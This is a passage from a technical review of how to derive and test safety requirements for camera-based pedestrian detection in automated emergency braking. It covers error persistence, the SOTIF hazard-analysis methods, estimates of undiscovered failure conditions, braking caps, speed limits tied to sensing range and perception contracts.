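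Salay and colleagues' final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is less reassuring than it looks because it applies to each frame of driving. They assumed a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, so a failure in one approach in 10,000 means a crash every 5,000 km. That spacing is deliberately pessimistic, but they also assumed that misses are independent, which is not a pessimistic assumption. They consider it appropriate for typical cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. If the detector missed the same 5.2% of vehicles in every frame, the chance of a dangerous approach in ordinary scenes would be more than 4,000 times what they calculated.

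### How long errors last

Some perception errors last far longer than they would if errors were independent from frame to frame. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording in which a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames. Independent misses at a rate of 5% would practically never produce such a long run. In another recording, the software tracked a nonexistent object for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common long runs are. A developer has to measure that for the model in question, on recordings that cover the vehicle's whole approach to a person.

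Simulations suggest that the length of perception dropouts is worth measuring. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another while its perception drops out at random. The length of the dropouts affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the dropouts were short.

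Persistence matters for false detections too. The example camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour. If the model falsely detects a person in the car's path in one frame in 10,000, and a single detection is enough to trigger the brakes, the car brakes unnecessarily three or four times an hour. Requiring three detections in a row would remove nearly all isolated errors, but not a false detection that lasts 19 seconds. It would also delay braking by two frames in every encounter, and if someone steps out 23 metres ahead, that delay results in an impact at 21 km/h.

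### Working back through the software

Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive the dangerous error patterns one component at a time, working back from the brakes. Their example car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle and brakes gently for 15 seconds, or 150 time steps. They calculate that the car cannot hit the vehicle if braking drops out for fewer than 19 of those steps. They then work out which tracker outputs would make the planner (the software that chooses the car's path and speed) stop braking, and which detector outputs would make the tracker lose the vehicle.

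Each stage of the derivation yields what computer scientists call a weakest precondition, the complete set of inputs that leads to a given result. Where this set is hard to describe, Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace it with a larger, simpler one, which errs on the safe side. They derive a testable requirement that fewer than 19 frames in 150 be missed, which ensures that missed detections cannot cause a collision in this scenario. The derivation stops at the neural network because nobody can describe the set of images that make it miss a vehicle, so testing has to measure how often it does.

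The method can also grade errors by the harm they cause. In this example, a dropout must last about 2 seconds before it can lead to any contact, and more than 3.6 seconds to cause an accident in the highest severity class. These limits are based on injury statistics for belted front-seat occupants. The pedestrian brake would need its own limits, because an impact that leaves a car's occupants unhurt can badly injure a pedestrian.

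Czarnecki and Kuwajima adjusted their calculation to a complete driving system and checked it in a simulator. The calculation predicted that the car could safely miss the stopped vehicle for up to 16 consecutive frames. They then simulated several numbers of consecutive missed frames, with 100 runs for each. At 23 missed frames the car never crashed, at 24 it crashed in 17% of runs, and at 27 it crashed every time. The prediction was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible while missing the obstacle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose a requirement that limits how often the detector misses 24 or more frames out of 56. The calculated limit of 16 seems the better choice, because 100 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 3%.

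Nine of those 16 frames come from the tracker's memory, which helps only with objects that the detector has already reported. The detector has not yet reported a pedestrian who has just appeared from behind a van, so the calculated limit in such encounters is seven frames, and developers should not credit the tracker with any tolerance for them.

### Scores that reflect the effect on driving

Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines missed and false detections into one score and ignores where an object is. Kaul and colleagues point out that a detector's score falls as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Several newer scores therefore weight objects by criticality, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous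 Driving* (2026) describes as the need to perceive an object in order to avoid a safety-critical situation.

One approach is to ask a planner. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a score called PKL, which compares what a planner would do with the true objects and with the detected ones:

$$\mathrm{PKL}(A)=\sum_{0<\Delta<T} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s))\big)$$

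Here o* stands for the true objects and A(s) for the objects that detector A reports from the sensor data s. The planner assigns a probability p to each position x that the car may occupy Δ seconds later. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are equal. In a simplified case with two options, suppose the planner stops with a probability of 90% when its input includes a pedestrian and 10% when the detector misses them. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the missed pedestrian is behind a fence and the planner's probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero.

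Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in a public detection contest and found it only somewhat correlated with mAP. The two scores therefore measure different things, but this does not make PKL a better guide to safety. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared several scores with the results of simulated driving. A planner-based score, the average distance between the planned positions, had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, and scores based on mAP correlated more strongly. The study used a single planner and is not conclusive, but it undermines the assumption that including a planner necessarily makes a score better at predicting collisions.

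Other scores replace the planner with simple physics. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake at each moment while the detector misses an object. For a stationary object at distance R, with speed v and delay t, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}$$

and the highest value during the miss is the object's score, the maximum deceleration rate. If the example car's model misses a standing pedestrian until they are 30 metres away, the score is 4.2 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. At 18 metres it is 8.7 m/s², which they can't. The developers can therefore turn this score directly into a requirement that it must not exceed 6 m/s² in more than one encounter in 1,000.

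For false detections, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking demand by the duration of the error. The phantom that lasted 19 seconds scored 7.2 m/s, so it could have slowed the car by 26 km/h. But braking at 6 m/s² for 1.2 seconds gives the same score and is much more dangerous for the people behind. A requirement against unnecessary braking should therefore also limit the peak braking demand.

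Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of the errors in two public datasets fell below their criticality thresholds. Most of the errors in an ordinary count therefore hardly matter for collisions, though the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. The scores can make an error look harmless because the recorded car behaved well. The vehicle that the detector missed for 16 seconds scored only 2.4 m/s² because the recorded car slowed down anyway, which a car relying on this detector might not have done. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their scores for finding and sorting failures, but do not regard them as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to its own perception.

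Researchers have also built scores from the geometry around the car and the pedestrian. *EPSM* (2025) draws a circle around each pedestrian with a diameter of eight times their speed, so it reaches as far as they could walk in four seconds in any direction. For someone walking at 1.5 m/s, the circle is 12 metres wide. By this formula alone, a person standing in the road would have no circle, so a developer would have to add a minimum size. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a score that places simple constraints on the predicted box. Kaul and colleagues explain that the box has to cover the whole object as seen from the car. An ordinary overlap score gives the same penalty to a box that is a metre too far away as to one that is a metre too near, although only the box that is too far away delays braking. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* also compares its score with collision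 rates in simulations where the car reacts, a check that recorded drives cannot provide.

### Safe distances as a test for errors

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for careful driving. The rules interpret the legal duty of care. A car that follows them should never cause an accident and should compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, although another driver may still hit it. For one car following another, RSS defines the minimum safe distance as

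$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and may accelerate at a during its response time ρ, after which it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_max. If the object ahead stands still and a is zero, the formula gives the 23 metres of the running example.

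Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish sensing mistakes that affect safety from those that affect only comfort. The safe distance makes this distinction precise. An error is safety-critical if the true distance is too short but the perceived distance and speeds make it look sufficient. Suppose the example car and the car in front both travel at 50 km/h, with a = 0, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 11 metres, but it increases to 17 metres if the front car travels at only 36 km/h.

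If a car is 14 metres behind another vehicle and estimates that vehicle's speed as 50 km/h when it is actually 36 km/h, it will treat an unsafe gap as safe. If it estimates 36 km/h when the actual speed is 50 km/h, it will brake unnecessarily. At a gap of 40 metres, neither error affects safety or braking. A requirement that limited the speed error to 10 km/h would reject all four cases. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) applies the same reasoning to position and speed errors, and concludes that a monitor needs to detect only the safety-critical ones.

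RSS does less to limit needless braking, which is a separate hazard in the pedestrian brake's hazard analysis. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal proof that cars obeying the rule for following distances do not collide, under RSS's model of their motion. But such a proof cannot make up for poor perception. If the camera overestimates the gap, the car can apply the rule correctly to that estimate and still follow too closely.

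### What the requirements depend on

Each of these derivations assumes a particular planner, a braking model and some behaviour by other road users. Even small changes to the running example alter the requirement on the perception model.

| Changed assumption | Distance needed to stop | Frames available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 m | 12 |
| The road is wet and the car slows at only 4 m/s² | 31 m | 6 |
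| The brakes take hold after 0.8 seconds | 27 m | 9 |
| The car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 26 m | 10 |
| A parked van hides the pedestrian until 30 m | 23 m | 5 |

The assumption about the pedestrian's behaviour is the hardest of these to justify. A person visible at 40 metres may be standing on the pavement, and a car that braked for everyone on a pavement would be unusable. If the person steps into the road when the car is 28 metres away, only the last three or four frames before the 23-metre mark show that the car has to stop. How many frames count therefore depends on how the controller predicts people's movements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameters of RSS open for discussion with regulators, and the permitted error depends on the values agreed.

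Scores that include a planner have the same weakness. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) warns that such a score may vary drastically between planners. Derived numbers can also remain in use after their assumptions no longer hold. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the nine and five missed frames from the example by Salay and colleagues for a detector that works on two-dimensional images. The numbers are valid there only if the tracker, frame rate, speed and brakes are the same as in the original example. Developers should record these assumptions next to each requirement and repeat the derivation when an update changes the brake controller, even if the perception model is unchanged.

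Some newer driving systems have no obvious component to which developers can assign a perception requirement. They consist mainly of neural networks that pass each other long lists of numbers that people cannot read as objects or distances. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say their backward derivation does not apply to such systems. Developers can still require the car to stop for a pedestrian, but they cannot turn this into a limit on missed detections if no component reports pedestrians.

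## Finding the conditions that make perception fail

Besides limiting late reports to one in 1,000 encounters, the developers of the pedestrian brake need to know when the model will report a person late. ISO 21448 devotes a clause to identifying potential functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. Analysts can start with a weakness, such as a camera that performs poorly in strong contrast, and ask what would expose it. They can also start with a condition, such as a low sun, and ask how it would affect the camera and the model.

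### One row of the analysis

Analysts usually record each combination as a row in a large table. A row for the pedestrian brake might look like the one below, which is laid out vertically and uses illustrative figures.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon, behind a pedestrian in dark clothes |
| Performance insufficiency | The camera shortens its exposure because of the sun, so the person becomes a dark shape without detail |
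| Insufficiency of specification | The data requirements list four lighting conditions, none of them with the sun in the picture |
| Wrong output | The model does not report the pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away |
| Vehicle behaviour | The car brakes 8 metres too late and hits the person at 35 km/h |
| Why the driver may not help | The same sun dazzles the driver |
| Candidate measures | A camera that handles more contrast; more backlit people in the training and test data; a radar; a limit of 38 km/h when driving towards a low sun |

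At 38 km/h, the car can stop within 15 metres. The entry about the driver matters because one cause can disable both the camera and the driver. Without that entry, an analyst might count on the driver to brake when the camera fails.

The row is a hypothesis until somebody tests it. On a test track, the team can place a dummy in dark or light clothes in front of the car, with and without the low sun. If the model also detects the dummy late when it is in light clothes, dark clothes are not part of the triggering condition, which is then more common than the analysts thought.

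### Guide words for vision

A checklist could have suggested the low sun. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) adapted hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to computer vision. They treat vision as a flow of information from the scene to the software and divide its path into seven locations, including the light sources, the medium the light crosses, the camera's optics and the algorithm. Each location has parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. Analysts combine every parameter with each of 17 guide words, such as "less", "reverse" and "faster", and write down what the combination could mean, what would follow from it and whether it would make the result worse. For example, applying "where else" to light gives light that reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction.

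The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations, some with several meanings and some with none. The resulting public list has 947 entries and took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. A developer removes the entries that do not apply to the task, then checks which of the remaining entries the test data cover.

Zendel and colleagues tested the list on six programs that calculate distance from a pair of camera images. Overall, the programs did clearly worse on the listed hazards than on average. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel and colleagues later tested nine such programs on five datasets and found that images with listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones. They also identified test cases that none of the datasets covered.

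Both results justify including the entries, but they do not show how many hazards the list lacks. By the time Hu and colleagues used the list in their experiments on human vision, it had grown to 1,470 entries, so the first version had either left hazards out or described them too broadly. The list also does not cover gaps in a particular model's training images, which may contain no umbrellas. Most entries change only one thing, but the failure in the row above requires both a low sun and dark clothes. The original 947 entries form 447,931 pairs, far more than a team could discuss.

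### Working back from the accident

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the accident and works back to its causes. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when giving it or leaving it out would be dangerous. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might do either in those situations.

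In the pedestrian brake, the dangerous case is that the controller does not command braking while somebody is in the car's path. This might happen because the controller treats the absence of a report as a clear road, or because the driver sees the pedestrian but waits for the car to brake. A vision checklist would not reveal either cause, because neither involves the image.

STPA was not designed for ISO 21448, and *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mismatch between them. STPA groups all causes under "causal factors", whereas ISO 21448 separates triggering conditions from functional insufficiencies. The paper therefore requires analysts to name one of each in every accident scenario. In its example, an automated shuttle drives over the kerb at a bus stop where somebody is waiting. The triggering condition is snow on the kerb, and the functional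 insufficiency is that the designers had not allowed for the kerb being covered.

STPA also has no systematic way to list operating conditions, so analysts who do not think of snow will miss this scenario. Ahlbrecht and colleagues add a step for describing the conditions, but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a complete description of an open road. They demonstrate their method on a simplified bus stop and do not compare its results with actual failures, so the share of conditions it misses is unknown.

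Conditions can also be missed when the analysis is split between teams. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies methods from ISO 21448 to the software that plans a car's path, and assumes that this software receives a complete list of surrounding objects every 50 milliseconds. That is a reasonable way to limit the analysis, but it leaves conditions such as low sun to the perception team, who cannot guarantee a complete list. An assessor should check the assumptions of each analysis against the findings of the others.

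Czarnecki and Kuwajima's cause-and-effect model, STEAM, narrows the search. It sorts the conditions in a scenario by whether they affect the sensor data and whether they affect the harm that wrong behaviour can do. The colour of an obstacle affects only the data, road friction only the harm, and the presence of the obstacle both. Analysts can ignore anything that affects neither. A triggering condition must affect the data, so friction is relevant for calculating stopping distances but not for finding missed detections. Their companion method, MoSAFE, described earlier, works backward to derive limits on missed frames, but it does not identify which images cause the misses.

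### Learning from recorded failures

Recordings can show how much each condition matters. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors, with arrows showing how they influence one another and a table of probabilities for each factor. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian brake measure how often the model reports a person too late and get these results.

| | Light clothes | Dark clothes |
|---|---|---|
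| No low sun | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Low sun behind the person | 0.1% | 5% |

If 5% of encounters involve a low sun and 30% involve dark clothes, independently of each other, both occur together in only 1.5% of encounters. These encounters account for more than half of the late reports. The overall rate of late reports is 0.14%, above the limit of 0.1%. An analyst who studied each factor separately would see that it doubles the rate, and might expect the two together to quadruple it from 0.05% to 0.2%. That would put the overall rate at 0.07%, within the limit.

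In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) used such a network to study why a laser-based detector missed vehicles. Experts chose the factors, including occlusion, reflections and weather, and drew the arrows between them. The probabilities came from labelled recordings. Adee then used statistical tests to select scenes for closer inspection, which led to the addition of traffic density, an everyday factor missing from the experts' network. Some of the selected scenes revealed errors in the labels rather than weaknesses of the detector. The thesis also lists rare events as a limitation of the method, since recordings can only show the effects of conditions that occur in them.

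Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that identifying triggering conditions "may neither be feasible nor necessary". A model may miss a person because of the background or a pattern of noise that nobody can describe. To prove the cause, a tester would need a second image that differs only in that respect, which is often impossible to make. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest dividing the operating conditions into groups, for example by weather and road type, and measuring the rate of dangerous errors in each.

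This works only if the test data in each group resemble the road. Suppose the developers put all dry days in one group, and the rates in the table apply to it. If the sun is low in 5% of encounters on the road but in only 1% of the test data, they will measure a rate of 0.08% and accept a brake that reports 0.14% of people late. They can give low sun its own group only if they already suspect it causes misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of known triggering conditions can help to choose the groups, and that knowing the cause can make a weakness easier to address. Searching for causes is therefore still useful, even though a safety argument need not explain every miss.

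A program can also search for failures by varying a simulated scene until the car breaks a rule, such as "the car must not touch a pedestrian". Some programs look for any failure, while others look for the most likely one or estimate how probable failures are. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe work by Dreossi and colleagues, who first ran the driving software with perfect perception to narrow down which situations to examine. For those situations, they generated images that the perception model got wrong, then searched among the images for a sequence that ended in a crash.

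When such a search finds a scene in which the car fails, someone still has to work out the triggering condition. If it finds no failure, the car may still be unsafe. The search also takes time. The 500 simulations Czarnecki and Kuwajima ran to check their braking calculation took 7.5 hours on a desktop computer, and they expected an unguided search to need orders of magnitude more.

The simulator also limits what the program can find. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes scenes by the positions of objects on a grid, which suits conditions such as clutter and narrow passages but cannot represent a low sun. Real recordings can show a low sun, but somebody has to find the relevant images. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, trained programs to pick out images with visual hazards, which saves work for hazards that are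 already on a list.

### Starting with the network's limitations

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assesses the harm that could result from five general limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes, heavy computing needs, a lack of explainability, implausible outputs and a lack of robustness to small changes in the image. It applies the ISO 26262 risk assessment to each limitation, along with the counterpart for cyberattacks, which also covers how somebody could exploit the limitation.

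They rate the attack risk as high for poor generalisation and lack of robustness. One of their examples is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network classify the road as empty. They rate implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, as a relatively low safety risk but a higher security risk, because an attacker could provoke them.

The comparison takes into account that an attacker can choose a condition because it is rare, which the other methods tend to overlook. A condition's frequency in recordings is therefore no guide to the risk. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, unsupported by measurements. The hazards are also too general for a test plan. For example, "Failure to detect objects in unseen conditions" could refer to an umbrella, a low sun or thousands of other things.

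### How well researchers have tested the methods

Much of the evidence so far comes from demonstrations on single cases. For *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) searched six databases and some external sources, then narrowed the 1,014 results to 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. They call for more research on how uncertainty in learned perception affects the SOTIF analysis, and for better ways to model scenarios and generate test cases from them.

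Their search terms required both "automated driving" and the name or number of the SOTIF standard, and they excluded work published before 2018. The review therefore omits *CV-HAZOP*, which addresses the same problem but appeared in 2015. It covers research that uses the standard's vocabulary better than it covers research on perception failures in general.

Language models could draft lists of triggering conditions quickly, but no published study appears to compare such a list with one written by experts. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites several studies on hazard analysis, including one that used ChatGPT for STPA. The closest comparison with an expert, *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), covers other engineering documents. Three language models produced nine sets of documents, each with 52 responses, and the researchers scored their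 similarity to a human expert's. When the researchers read the highest-scoring set closely, they found that some parts came close to the expert's work, but they also identified three kinds of failure, which often occurred together.

A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a list is sound. A useful study of triggering conditions would count the experts' entries that the language model missed, and test how many of the entries it added make a perception model fail.

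### Estimating what is still missing

However developers search, they will want to know how many failure conditions they have not found. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they have caught. They have probably missed few species if most have turned up repeatedly, but more if many have turned up only once.

Suppose the developers examine 200 encounters in which the pedestrian brake reacted too late, and assign each to a triggering condition. They find 30 conditions, of which 12 occurred once and 6 occurred twice. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next late reaction will have a new cause:

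$$p_{new} \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

Here f₁ is the number of conditions seen exactly once and n is the number of late reactions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%. If the brake reacts late in one encounter in 1,000, the undiscovered conditions cause a late reaction in about 6 encounters in 100,000. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of conditions still undiscovered as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. This gives 144 / 12 = 12 conditions.

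Two teams can make a similar estimate from their lists. If one team finds 40 conditions and the other 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 are missing. The estimate assumes the teams search independently. Engineers with the same training tend to think of the same conditions, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Zendel and colleagues had several people analyse each location before they compared results, so their notes could have supported such an estimate.

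Rare conditions take much longer to find than common ones. Finding every condition that causes late reactions is like the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets somebody must buy to complete a set of cards. If 50 conditions each caused an equal share of late reactions, the developers would need to examine an average of 225 late reactions to see every condition. But a condition that causes one late reaction in 10,000 would take an average of 10,000 late reactions to appear once.

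All these calculations assume that the developers can tell when two failures have the same cause. If they file a backlit pedestrian in dark clothes under "low sun", the combination never counts as a new discovery. If they record the clothes, the background, the road surface and the exact position of the sun, no two of the 200 late reactions will be alike, and the Good–Turing estimate will be 100%, whereas filing everything under "poor visibility" makes it zero. Twenty factors that can each be present or absent form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the developers cannot tell from the data which of these to count as conditions.

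The estimates also apply only to the conditions under which the developers collected the failures. Summer test drives reveal little about failures in snow, and the count omits late reactions that nobody notices. A high estimate is good evidence that the search is unfinished, but a low one is much weaker evidence that it is complete. The estimates become outdated as new kinds of vehicle and clothing appear on the road and as the model changes. Once the developers retrain the model with more examples of backlit pedestrians, it may start to miss people it used to detect, and the 200 late reactions no longer show how the model in the car behaves.

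## Hazards that can be bounded by design

Developers will never find every condition that makes the pedestrian model fail, but they can design the rest of the car to limit the harm from a wrong output. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) apply four general safety engineering strategies to machine learning: inherently safe design, safety margins, safe failure and procedural safeguards for the people who use the car. They believe inherently safe AI is still far off, so they concentrate on detecting a model's errors and making it more robust. Other components can give the car some inherent safety even if the model has none, because they control how hard the car brakes, how fast it goes and where it drives.

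### Limited authority

Suppose the brake controller never brakes harder than 4 m/s² or for longer than 0.8 seconds in response to the camera model. A false detection then slows the car by at most 3.2 m/s (4 × 0.8), for example from 50 km/h to 38.5 km/h. This limit holds for any model output, including errors nobody anticipated. In ISO's example of a misread road sign, the car brakes "at X g for Y seconds", and the cap limits both X and Y.

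The cap most benefits the people in the vehicle behind. Suppose a second car follows at the same speed and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Without the cap, if the first car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² and the second driver then brakes equally hard, the second car needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision. With the cap, it needs about 5 metres, even if the second driver brakes at only 4 m/s².

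ISO suggests choosing such limits by comparing the unwanted intervention with something drivers already handle. In its example, a lane-keeping system steers when it should not, and the developers can compare the resulting change of course with the effect of a sideways gust of wind and limit the steering accordingly. The comparison depends on somebody holding the wheel, since a gust is harmless only if the driver corrects for it. A self-driving car would need a different justification.

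The cap must also work independently of the model and cover repeated errors. One false detection in the recordings described earlier lasted 19 seconds. If the controller could start a new 0.8-second intervention after a 0.2-second pause, a false detection of that length would stop the car in 4.3 seconds. The developers therefore also have to limit the total loss of speed over a longer period.

A cap on braking does nothing about missed detections, and it weakens the response to correct ones. If a person is standing 23 metres ahead, the uncapped car stops just in time, but the capped car hits them at 38 km/h unless the driver brakes. Developers can reduce this problem by allowing the full 6 m/s² of braking once a second sensor confirms the obstacle. The camera model alone can still slow the car by no more than 3.2 m/s, but the cap no longer applies when both sensors are wrong together, and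 developers can find out how often that happens only by testing.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid an object without identifying it. A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long the reflections take to return, about 150 nanoseconds for an object 23 metres away. Software can then treat anything in the car's path that rises more than, say, 20 centimetres above the road as an obstacle. This rule uses only positions and lengths, so developers can write it down completely and test it with boxes of known size.

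The person lying under a blanket counts as an obstacle under this rule, even though the developers had written no requirement for that case. Laser beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart are 8 centimetres apart at 23 metres, so three or four rows hit a blanket 30 centimetres high. At 80 metres the rows are 28 centimetres apart, so perhaps one hits the blanket, and software may dismiss that single return as noise. The developers can calculate this limit before they build anything, which they can't do for a trained model.

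Radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and a low sun does not affect it. But a standing person returns a weak echo, while manhole covers and metal signs return strong ones, so developers often make the software discount echoes from stationary objects. This removes much of the protection for a pedestrian who is standing still.

A camera can contribute through free-space estimation, in which a model marks the drivable road in the image and the car treats everything else as blocked. Objects of unknown classes are then obstacles by default, so the method does not depend on a list of classes. However, the model still depends on training data to learn what a road looks like, and it may mark a grey blanket as asphalt.

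All these methods assume that dangerous things are solid and visible to the sensor and that harmless things are not. They may miss glass, because the laser can pass through it, and holes in the road, which do not rise above the surface. Spray, exhaust fumes and plastic bags can produce reflections that make the car brake unnecessarily. Developers who add class-independent detection to reduce missed detections should therefore expect more false detections, and may need to cap the braking that these cause.

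### Speed tied to sensing range

An obstacle detector helps only if the car can stop within the distance the detector covers. The assured sensing range is the distance within which the sensors would reveal an obstacle if there were one. For a range R, a delay t and a deceleration a, the stopping-distance formula gives the highest safe speed as

$$v_{max} = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2R}{a}} - t\right)$$

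With the running example's delay of half a second, the limits for a stationary obstacle are as follows.

| Assured range | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 18 m | 43 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 17 km/h |

In the earlier example, the model detected people in dark clothes at night only within 18 metres. If the developers can show that it reliably detects them within that distance, a speed limit of 43 km/h on dry roads compensates for the short range. They do not have to find out why the model fails beyond 18 metres.

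The range is difficult to assure with a camera. When the camera model detects nothing, the road may be clear or the model may have missed somebody, so a lack of detections is not evidence of range. Lidar provides better evidence, because reflections from the road surface 20 metres ahead show that the light reached that point and came back. A bend, a crest or fog shortens the range, and the car then has to slow down.

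The limits in the table do not hold for moving obstacles. On a single-track road, an oncoming car that brakes equally hard uses up half the visible distance, so 20 metres of visibility allows only 30 km/h. A person can also step out from behind a parked van when the car is 2 metres away. The car could stop in time only at 10 km/h or less, and no carmaker could sell a car that passed every parked van that slowly.

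An emergency brake does not set the car's speed, so this measure suits automated driving functions better. For those functions, ISO includes the vehicle's speed and sensing capabilities among the conditions an ODD can contain, so developers can write the relation between speed and sensing range into the ODD.

### Restricting the operational design domain

ISO 21448 lists functional restrictions among its measures for improving SOTIF. If a model performs poorly on a type of road, at a time of day or in a kind of weather, the developers can exclude that condition from the ODD. In the earlier illustration with low sun and dark clothes, excluding low sun cuts the share of late reports from 0.14% to 0.065%, which is below the 0.1% limit.

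Excluding low sun from the ODD is an improvement for a function that drives the car, because a person then drives instead or the car stays parked. For the emergency brake, it makes matters worse. The model reports 1.6% of people too late in low sun, but switching the brake off there removes automatic braking for everyone. The share of all encounters without timely braking rises from 0.14% to about 5%, even though the function now meets its limit within the ODD. Switching the brake off could still be right if it often braked unnecessarily in low sun. An assessor should always ask who or what takes over outside the ODD.

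A restriction also works only for conditions that the car can recognise before they cause harm. The car can predict a low sun from the date, the time and its heading, but it has no comparable way to predict a pedestrian with an umbrella.

### Perception contracts

Besides limiting what the car can do with a wrong output, developers can calculate how wrong the output can be before the car becomes unsafe. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with an imprecise speedometer. If it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps the needle 5 below the limit will never speed, whatever the cause of the error.

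Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, turn this into a formal method. It starts with a system that has perfect perception. For this system, engineers prove an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step and guarantees safety. A perception contract is then a relation PC between the true value p and the estimated value p̂ with the following property:

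$$PC(p,\hat p) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a controller that acts on } \hat p \text{ preserves the invariant}$$

This must be true in every state that satisfies the invariant and has the true value p. If the perception model meets the contract at every step, the system stays safe. The proof is by induction, because the invariant holds at the start and each step that meets the contract preserves it. The proof also requires that the mathematical model cover everything the real surroundings can do.

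Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and the controller orders full braking once the estimated distance to a pedestrian falls to 26 metres, then brakes until the car stops. A contract for the pedestrian brake might preserve the invariant that the pedestrian is at least 23 metres away or the controller has already ordered braking. The car moves 1.4 metres per frame, so if the true distance is more than 24.4 metres, the pedestrian will still be at least 23 metres away at the next frame, and any estimate preserves the invariant. Between 23 and 24.4 metres, the controller has to order braking at once, so the contract requires that the estimate not exceed 26 metres.

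The permitted error therefore depends on the true state. At 40 metres the model may output any value or none, but at 24.4 metres it may overestimate the distance by at most 1.6 metres. This contract does not limit underestimates, which would make the car brake too early or for no reason. The developers would need a second contract or a cap on braking to handle those.

### Contracts for lane keeping

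The contract for the brake is short enough to write by hand. Astorga and colleagues believe that contracts for real systems are usually too long for that, so they wrote a program that derives them from a model's outputs. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that includes all the acceptable estimates in the training data. A solver then checks whether every estimate the formula allows would preserve the invariant. If the solver finds a counterexample, the learning algorithm proposes another formula.

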